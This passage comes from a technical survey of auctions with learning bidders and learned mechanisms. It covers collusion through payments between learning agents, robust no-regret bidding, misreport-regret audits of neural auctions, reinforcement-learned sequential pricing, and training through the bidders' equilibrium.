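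Payments work less well in a first-price auction, because an agent whose rival bids zero lowers its own bid, and the rival then starts to compete. The first user still gains by paying the other agent 0.25 whenever that agent bids zero. The first user then earns about 0.56 per round instead of 0.5, and the second earns 0.25 instead of nothing. The seller's revenue falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that with mean-based agents, a first-price auction without payments is never stable, because some user always gains by introducing payments.

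Bidding rings that share their gains are an old problem in auctions, and regulators deal with them through the law. But in the model, ordinary learning software can join a ring without any agreement, because it responds to payments from other agents as it would to any other payoff. The model assumes that users know one another's values and that their agents can pay each other, for example through a blockchain.

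### Algorithms that resist a planner

A planner can earn no more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with no swap regret, meaning one that could not have gained by replacing any of its bids with another wherever it used that bid. Hartline's proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In each group, the learner was playing a best response to the planner's average behavior. The planner could have committed to that behavior, so it cannot have earned more than its Stackelberg value in any group. In the game above, such a learner would start a fresh record when it moved to Right, find at once that Middle was better, and leave the planner with a loss.

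The protection can need many rounds to take effect. Suppose a planner earns 1 each time the learner plays Left, and the learner loses only 0.01 each time. A learner whose swap regret is 0.01 per round could then play Left in every round.

Bidders whose values change need a further condition to avoid being exploited. Braverman and colleagues designed an algorithm that also avoids regret relative to how it behaved when its value was lower. The buyer with value 0.5 did not make this comparison when it kept buying after round 800. Behaving as though one's value were lower is much like reporting a lower value, so the average purchases and payments of a buyer using this algorithm satisfy the conditions of a truthful auction. The seller then does best by setting Myerson's reserve in every round.

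That algorithm learns slowly when values can fall anywhere in a range. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*, put its hindsight regret at order T^(7/8). After a million rounds this is about 0.18 per round, ignoring constants, compared with 0.001 for a rate of √T. Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024) found that a much simpler method, online gradient ascent, also protects a bidder in first-price auctions. Cai and colleagues then showed that almost any no-regret algorithm gives this protection if it learns from a different score, as did Zhao (2026) independently in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*.

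An ordinary learner gives a bid credit for the surplus it earned. The new method gives credit for what the bid would earn at the margin. For one bidder in a first-price auction, the argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the bidder wins whenever its value is above a threshold w. Let q be the probability of such a value.
2. Give each winning bid a score of w minus the bid, and each losing bid a score of zero. This is the bidder's gain from using the bid slightly more often, since the extra wins would come at values close to w.
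3. The bidder's average score equals q × w minus its average payment. The seller could earn q × w by posting a price of w, so this amount is at most Myerson's revenue. The seller's actual revenue is therefore at most Myerson's revenue minus the average score.
4. A bid of zero never scores below zero. A learner with little hindsight regret in these scores has a total score close to zero or higher, so the seller can exceed Myerson's revenue by no more than that regret.

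For example, suppose a bidder's values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the reserve is 0.5. The bidder bids 0.5 when its value is above 0.8 and zero otherwise. The winning bid scores 0.3, and the average score is 0.06. On average, a posted price of 0.8 would earn the seller 0.16, and the bidder pays 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

Under this scoring, the seller gains little by giving items away. The bidder soon wins at every value, and the threshold falls to the lowest value. If the lowest value is zero, further free items add nothing to the score, so the seller has no accumulated score to exploit when it raises the price.

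With 101 possible bids, the seller's extra revenue after a million rounds is at most about 0.002 per round, ignoring constants. The bound for gradient ascent is about 0.01. Cai and colleagues also construct a case in which a buyer beats every fixed bidding strategy in hindsight, but the seller still earns more than Myerson's revenue by a constant amount per round. Low hindsight regret in the ordinary sense is therefore not enough to prevent exploitation, which depends on the score.

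The two papers make different assumptions. Cai and colleagues consider one buyer in a first-price auction who learns the price to beat after each round. The algorithm estimates the distribution of the buyer's values as it goes, so the buyer doesn't need to know it in advance. Zhao allows several bidders and a seller who changes the auction format every round, as long as a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing. But each bidder must know the distribution of its own values, and the limit on revenue holds only if all of them use such an algorithm.

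These results limit how much a seller can take from learning bidders, but they do not stop a user from misreporting to an agent. Kolumbus and colleagues note that existing protections against manipulation and collusion do not cover payments between agents, because such payments change the game the agents are learning.

### Evidence from real markets

Real bidders look like the learners in these models. Hartline reports that bids in frequent advertising auctions go through cycles and generally look like the output of algorithms, and the Bing data are broadly consistent with low hindsight regret. This shows that the conditions for exploitation exist, but not that anyone is exploiting the bidders.

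There is little direct evidence on whether sellers exploit learning bidders. Braverman and colleagues observe that an advertiser may be the only bidder for a search term, such as its own company's name, and then faces only the reserve price. Search engines don't generally publish how they set reserves, and Braverman and colleagues cite only anecdotal evidence that reserves in such auctions change over time. A search engine that also supplies the bidding software would know exactly how that software learns. Kolumbus and Nisan ask whether such software really optimizes for the advertiser, but their simulations cannot answer the question. They expect the effects they found to be smaller in practice, where many advertisers compete and values vary from auction to auction.

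To detect exploitation of learning bidders, an outside researcher would need a platform's records of the reserve prices that each advertiser faced. Even a reserve that fell steadily during a campaign would be ambiguous evidence, because a seller that was only lowering its estimate of demand would produce the same pattern.

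## Whether learned auctions hold up against bidders who adapt

Bidders can exploit a learned auction if it lets them gain by lying about their values. RegretNet and RegretFormer penalize this gain, called regret, but don't eliminate it, so their revenue figures are reliable only if the remaining gains are too small to matter. Exactly truthful designs such as GemNet don't need this assumption. Researchers disagree about whether approximate truthfulness is enough when bidders search for profitable lies.

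### How well a computer finds the best lie

Researchers measure misreport regret by running the step-by-step search for lies from RegretNet's training, with more steps and often more starting reports, and keeping the best lie it finds. You et al. showed in January 2026 that researchers had used very different settings for this search. RegretNet used 1,000 starting reports and 2,000 steps, RegretFormer used one starting report and 1,000 steps, and ALGnet (Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg, 2020, *Auction learning as a two-player game*) used 300 starting reports and 300 steps, with a step size a hundredth of the others'.

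You and colleagues then measured each network with the others' settings. The table shows misreport regret with three bidders and ten items.

| Network | RegretNet's search | ALGnet's search | RegretFormer's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 0.0048 | 0.0016 | 0.0039 |
| RegretFormer | 0.011 | 0.144 | 0.005 |

Each figure is the gain from lies that a search found, so a network's true misreport regret is at least the highest figure in its row. RegretFormer's measured regret was 28 times as high with ALGnet's search settings as with its own. But ALGnet's settings found the least regret in the other two networks, so no setting is reliable for every auction.

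One reason the search fails is that its steps can be too small or too large. Each step changes a report by the step size times the slope of the bidder's surplus. With a step size of 0.001 and a slope of 0.5, 300 steps move a report by only 0.15, so the search stops before reaching the best lie if it is further away. With a step size of 0.1 and the same slope, each step moves the report by 0.05, and the search can jump over a narrow range of profitable reports.

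The search's starting points also matter. Suppose a learned rule charges 0.5 for an item but, because of a training error, charges only 0.1 to anyone who reports between 0.10 and 0.12. Outside that range, small changes in the report make no difference, so the search has no slope to follow. A random start lands in the range 2% of the time, so at least one of 300 starts almost certainly lands there. If the low price requires reports in that range for two items at once, the chance that at least one of 300 starts lands there falls to 11%.

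More computation finds more regret, but the search takes much longer. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, a search with 300 starts and 100 steps took 3 hours and found a regret of 0.00015. A search with 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps took 217 hours and found 0.0052, about 35 times as much. Most of the increase came from the extra steps, which suggests that the shorter search stopped too soon.

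### Searching one item at a time

You and colleagues' own method begins with lies about single items:

1. For each item, keep the bidder's other reports honest and try 1,000 evenly spaced reports for that item. Record the best one and its gain.
2. Build starting points from these results. One combines the best lies for all the items, and each of the others uses the best lie for a single item.
3. Run the usual step-by-step search from these starting points.

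With ten items, the first step needs 10,000 trials per bidder. Trying every combination of reports would need 10^30.

Misreport regret is at least the largest gain from lying about a single item, because the bidder could always tell just that lie. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, that gain was 0.0022, but ALGnet's own search had found a regret of only 0.0016, so it had missed even some lies about one item.

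In auctions small enough for the computer to check every combination, the new method came within about 0.00001 of the exact answer. With five bidders and ten items, it took 1.2 hours to match the result of a 217-hour search.

The method can still miss lies that benefit a bidder only when the bidder misreports the values of several items together, as in the two-item case above. You et al. therefore added 240 random or slightly altered starting points to the search for RegretFormer. The lies they found do benefit the bidder, but a better search might find lies with larger gains.

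### What happens to the revenue claims

The table compares each network's regret as measured with its original settings and with the new method. RegretFormer appears twice for the smaller auction, with two budgets for misreport regret.

| Network | Bidders and items | Original regret | New regret | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 2 and 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.878 |
| RegretFormer, looser budget | 2 and 2 | 0.0006 | 0.022 | 0.902 |
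| RegretFormer, tighter budget | 2 and 2 | 0.00004 | 0.018 | 0.862 |
| RegretNet | 3 and 10 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 3 and 10 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 3 and 10 | 0.005 | 0.366 | 6.18 |

RegretNet's figures hold up when bidders adapt, but RegretFormer's 12% revenue advantage over RegretNet in the larger auction does not, because it was calculated as if bidders report honestly, when they have a lot to gain by lying. Tightening RegretFormer's regret budget did not solve the problem. With two bidders and two items, the version with the tighter budget earned less than GemNet, which is exactly truthful.

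Rahme and colleagues' paper gives a formula for the revenue a seller would lose by eliminating misreport regret when there is only one bidder. The formula uses the average revenue from honest reports and the average misreport regret. The seller can make the auction truthful by reducing every price by the same fraction and letting the bidder choose among all the outcomes.

1. At the old prices, switching from the honest outcome, priced at p, to any other outcome gains the bidder at most its regret r.
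2. The discount is d × p on the honest outcome and d × p′ on another outcome priced at p′. The bidder prefers a cheaper outcome only if d × (p − p′) is at most r, so p′ is at least p − r/d.
3. Average revenue is therefore at least (1 − d) × (P − R/d). The best discount is d = √(R/P), which guarantees revenue of (√P − √R)².

If an auction has revenue of 1 and regret of 0.01, a seller who offers a 10% discount is guaranteed revenue of at least 0.81. Regret equal to 1% of revenue can cost up to 19% of revenue.

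In figures from You and colleagues for one bidder and two items, the conversion reverses the ranking of RegretFormer and RegretNet. Before it, RegretFormer with the looser budget earned 0.575 and RegretNet 0.553, both above the true optimum of 0.549. After it, RegretFormer guarantees 0.514 and RegretNet 0.531.

The proof does not extend to several bidders, since two of them might choose the same item. Rahme and colleagues call the general case a major open problem, although a similar result holds if reporting honestly only has to be a bidder's best strategy on average over the rivals' honest reports.

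Misreport regret may exaggerate the danger because it assumes that the liar knows every rival's report, and a bidder who has to guess them gains less on average. But it also considers only one liar at a time. In a first-price auction with two bidders and uniform values, the seller would earn two thirds on average if both reported honestly, and each bidder could gain one sixth on average by lying if it knew the other's report. Once both adapt, the seller earns only one third. Revenue from honest reports is therefore a poor guide to what an auction with large misreport regret will earn. For networks like RegretNet, where regret is small, nobody has measured how much revenue remains when all the bidders adapt.

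### Looking inside a trained auction

Another kind of audit examines the network's internal calculations. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (November 2026) does this for CITransNet, a Transformer that sets allocations and payments using descriptions of the bidders and items. The main test has two bidders and five items.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the 64 numbers in one hidden layer as a combination of 512 features, of which at most 32 are active for any pair of bidder and item. Replacing the hidden layer with this reconstruction barely changed the auction's allocations and payments. They then tested the features in two ways:

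- A language model wrote a short description of each feature, and the same model in a separate session used it to predict in which auctions the feature would be active. When it predicted activity, it was right 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing.
- The researchers switched each feature off, halved it and doubled it, and recorded how the auction's outcome changed. For 165 of the 512 features, the outcome they had chosen beforehand, such as revenue or a bidder's surplus, moved steadily in the expected direction.

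Strengthening 26 of the 165 features also raised measured misreport regret, the incentive to lie, and strengthening 17 lowered it. Doubling one feature linked to a bidder's surplus raised average regret by 0.033, a large change for an auction designed to keep it near zero. In a one-item version, another feature was almost inactive when Myerson's rule would have left the item unsold, and doubling it moved the network's payments closer to Myerson's.

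These regret results depend on a light search with 20 starts and 200 steps, repeated three times. Even CITransNet's original search, with 100 starts and 200 steps, underestimated regret by a factor of 6 in one setting and 20 in another, according to You and colleagues. A large increase in regret is still convincing because the light search found lies that benefit bidders, but a small decrease may only mean that such lies became harder to find. The researchers suggest adjusting features to improve an auction's incentives, but have not yet built such an auction.

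### A second network that proposes lies

ALGnet makes the search for lies part of the training. One network, the auctioneer, sets allocations and payments, and another, the misreporter, takes the bidders' values and proposes a false report for each bidder. They train together in a loop:

1. Draw a batch of value profiles.
2. Update the misreporter several times to raise the surplus that bidders get from its false reports in the current auction.
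3. Update the auctioneer once to increase √P − √R − R, where R is the total gain from the misreporter's lies. The extra − R is there because it sped up training.
4. Early in training, occasionally restart the misreporter from scratch.

The misreporter can reuse what it learned from similar profiles, while RegretNet searches for the best lie separately for each one. The score in step 3 also stays the same throughout training, so it doesn't need the retuning that RegretNet's penalty does. When Rahme and colleagues trained RegretNet for five bidders and ten items with settings chosen for one bidder and two items, its revenue fell by about 30%.

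ALGnet's revenue matched RegretNet's in tests with one bidder and two items, where the optimal auction is known, and in larger auctions with up to five bidders and ten items. In the largest auction, ALGnet earned 6.781 and RegretNet 6.778, a difference far smaller than the variation between ALGnet's training runs.

In another test, one bidder's values for two items were drawn uniformly between 0 and an upper limit that rose steadily from 1 to 2. ALGnet kept adapting as the values changed, while a RegretNet trained only on the original values did not.

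The misreporter stands in for real bidders during training, so training does not correct the auction rules for profitable lies that the misreporter misses. The higher regret that You and colleagues report for ALGnet in large auctions shows that such lies remain. A real bidder can also keep searching for them after training ends, when the rules no longer change. The misreporter is trained to find the best lies against honest rivals, so training never includes several bidders adapting to one another.

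### Posting prices to one bidder at a time

A designer doesn't need to simulate misreports if the auction format ensures that bidders can never gain from misreporting. In a sequential price mechanism, the seller visits the bidders one at a time and offers each a price for every item still available. Each bidder gets one turn and can't change the prices it sees, so its best choice is to buy whatever gives it the highest surplus.

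Brero, Eden and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Sequential Price Mechanisms*, trained the seller's rule with reinforcement learning. Their model is an MDP in which the seller cannot see part of the state:

1. The computer draws the bidders' values, which the seller's policy does not observe.
2. The policy chooses which bidder to visit next and what prices to offer.
3. The simulated bidder buys its best set of items, and the policy observes the purchase.
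4. After the last visit, the policy receives a reward, which can be welfare, revenue or the value obtained by the worst-off bidder.
5. The learning algorithm PPO adjusts the policy to increase the average reward.

In a simple case, two bidders each value an item at 1 or 3, independently and with equal probability. The seller offers it to the first bidder at a price of 2 and, if that bidder declines, gives it to the second for free. The item then always goes to a bidder with the highest value, and average welfare is 2.5. Average welfare is 2 if the first bidder gets the item for free, and 2.25 if both bidders are offered it at a price of 2.

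With more items and bidders, the best prices also depend on earlier purchases. Suppose a seller offers two identical items to three bidders in turn. If the first bidder buys, the seller should charge the second a high price to save the last item for someone who values it highly. If the first does not buy, the seller should charge low prices so that both items sell. When bidders' values are correlated, the order in which the seller visits them can matter too, because the seller can learn from one bidder's decision what the others are likely to want.

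Brero and colleagues report that PPO learned optimal or nearly optimal mechanisms in several settings, including some built around such cases. But offering prices to bidders one at a time limits what a seller can earn. With one item and two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best prices are 0.625 for the first bidder and 0.5 for the second, which earn 0.391 on average, compared with 0.417 for Myerson's auction.

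The simulated buyers are realistic as long as real ones care only about their surplus in this sale. As with menus, a wrong distribution of values worsens the seller's prices but gives bidders no reason to lie. Other multi-round formats don't have this protection. Thoma and colleagues, who trained bidders for multi-round auctions, consider a sale in which identical items are sold one at a time and each winner leaves. If the rivals bid their true values, a bidder does best to lose on purpose until the last round, when the strongest rivals have gone.

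### Learning through the bidders' equilibrium

A seller who wants to keep a non-truthful format, such as a first-price auction, in which winners pay their own bids, has to predict how bidders will respond to each change in the rules. Suppose two bidders have uniform values, and the seller starts charging 110% of the winning bid. In the new equilibrium, bids fall by a factor of 1.1 and revenue stays at 0.333. A learning algorithm that assumed bids would stay the same would predict that revenue rises to 0.367, and would keep raising the charge.

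Ho, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design*, include the response in training. One neural network decides who wins, each winner pays its own bid, and a small network for each bidder turns values into bids. The loop has four steps:

1. Hold the rules fixed and adjust the bidding networks until no bidder gains by a small change to its strategy.
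2. Solve a second, slightly altered game in which every bidder also has a tiny stake in the seller's revenue. The change in the bidders' strategies shows how sensitive they are.
3. Use this to calculate how a change in the rules would affect revenue, both directly and through the bids.
4. Adjust the rules slightly to raise revenue, and start the next round from the current bidding strategies.

The simple version of step 2 works only if each bidder's strategy affects the others' incentives in the same way that their strategies affect its own. Auctions often don't meet this condition, so Ho and colleagues modify the second game to correct for the difference. Their method avoids second derivatives, which take a lot of computation when there are many bidders.

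They tested it with two bidders in three settings. The benchmark is the optimal truthful auction for one item and GemNet for two.

| Setting | Learned auction | Truthful benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One item, both values uniform 0 to 1 | 0.404 | 0.417 |
| One item, values uniform 0 to 4/3 and 0 to 4/5 | 0.435 | 0.453 |
| Two items, all values uniform 0 to 1 | 0.842 | 0.878 |

The learned auctions earned 3% to 4% less than the benchmarks. In the first setting, the gap comes from the learning, because an ordinary first-price auction with a reserve of 0.5 earns 0.417 in equilibrium.

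A non-truthful auction can earn more than any truthful one when the bids a bidder can make depend on their value. Ho and colleagues give an example with one bidder whose value is uniform between 0 and 1. The bidder can bid more than 1 only if their value is below two thirds. The seller charges one third for bids above 1 and two thirds for lower bids. It earns one third on average, while the best truthful auction earns a quarter. The limit on bids works like a low-income discount that requires proof of income. Few auctions have such a convenient limit, but budgets can also restrict bids.

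The convergence guarantee for the general method requires a single equilibrium, but an auction may have several or none. Ho and colleagues therefore begin with rules close to a first-price auction and change them slowly, so the bidding networks can follow one equilibrium as it moves. Real bidders may not reach that equilibrium. Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners, for instance, bid far below the equilibrium in first-price auctions, so a designer who trained an auction on equilibrium bids would overestimate what these bidders pay.

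Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, speed up the equilibrium step with a network trained in advance to predict the equilibrium of any game up to a certain size. A second network proposes rules and is trained to improve the outcome when players respond as the first network predicts. The predicted response is a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, the kind of long-run average play that no-regret learners produce.

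They tested this on three problems outside auctions, including contracts that pay people for results and taxes that steer jobs to different machines. In the contract problem with coarse correlated equilibria, the learned contracts raised the employer's payoff by 0.33 according to the prediction network, but by 0.20 when an exact solver computed the equilibrium. With correlated equilibria, the corresponding gains were 0.25 and 0.05. The researchers suspect that the network proposing the rules was exploiting errors in the network predicting the responses. They suggest training the predictor further on the games the first network generates, much as ALGnet keeps training its misreporter.

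### Replacing simulated bidders with real ones

Rawat lists dependence on accurate simulators among the main limits of reinforcement learning in economics. A designer can address this by fitting the simulated bidders to real bids. *Reinforcement Mechanism Design, with Applications to Dynamic Pricing in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2017) trains a neural network on data from a major Chinese search engine to predict how advertisers will bid. A search algorithm then uses this model to simulate future auctions and choose reserve prices. In simulations, revenue was much higher than with other pricing strategies. But a model trained on logs may predict poorly when reserve prices differ from those in the logs, so a live test would be more convincing.

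The method in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2026) needs no model of the participants. The designer sets the rules, observes how participants act, and solves a linear program to measure how far their behavior is from any that could be socially optimal. The algorithm then tries small random changes to the rules and moves in the direction that shrinks this gap. It converges to rules that bring the gap to zero if any exist, and otherwise finds the rules with the smallest gap.

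The designer aims for social optimality rather than revenue. It does not have to know anyone's payoffs, only that they satisfy some general conditions, such as diminishing returns, but it has to observe participants' strategies under each set of rules. The claim that self-interested play becomes socially optimal also assumes that this play is an equilibrium. If participants are still learning, the designer can improve the outcome of their current behavior, but they may change that behavior later.
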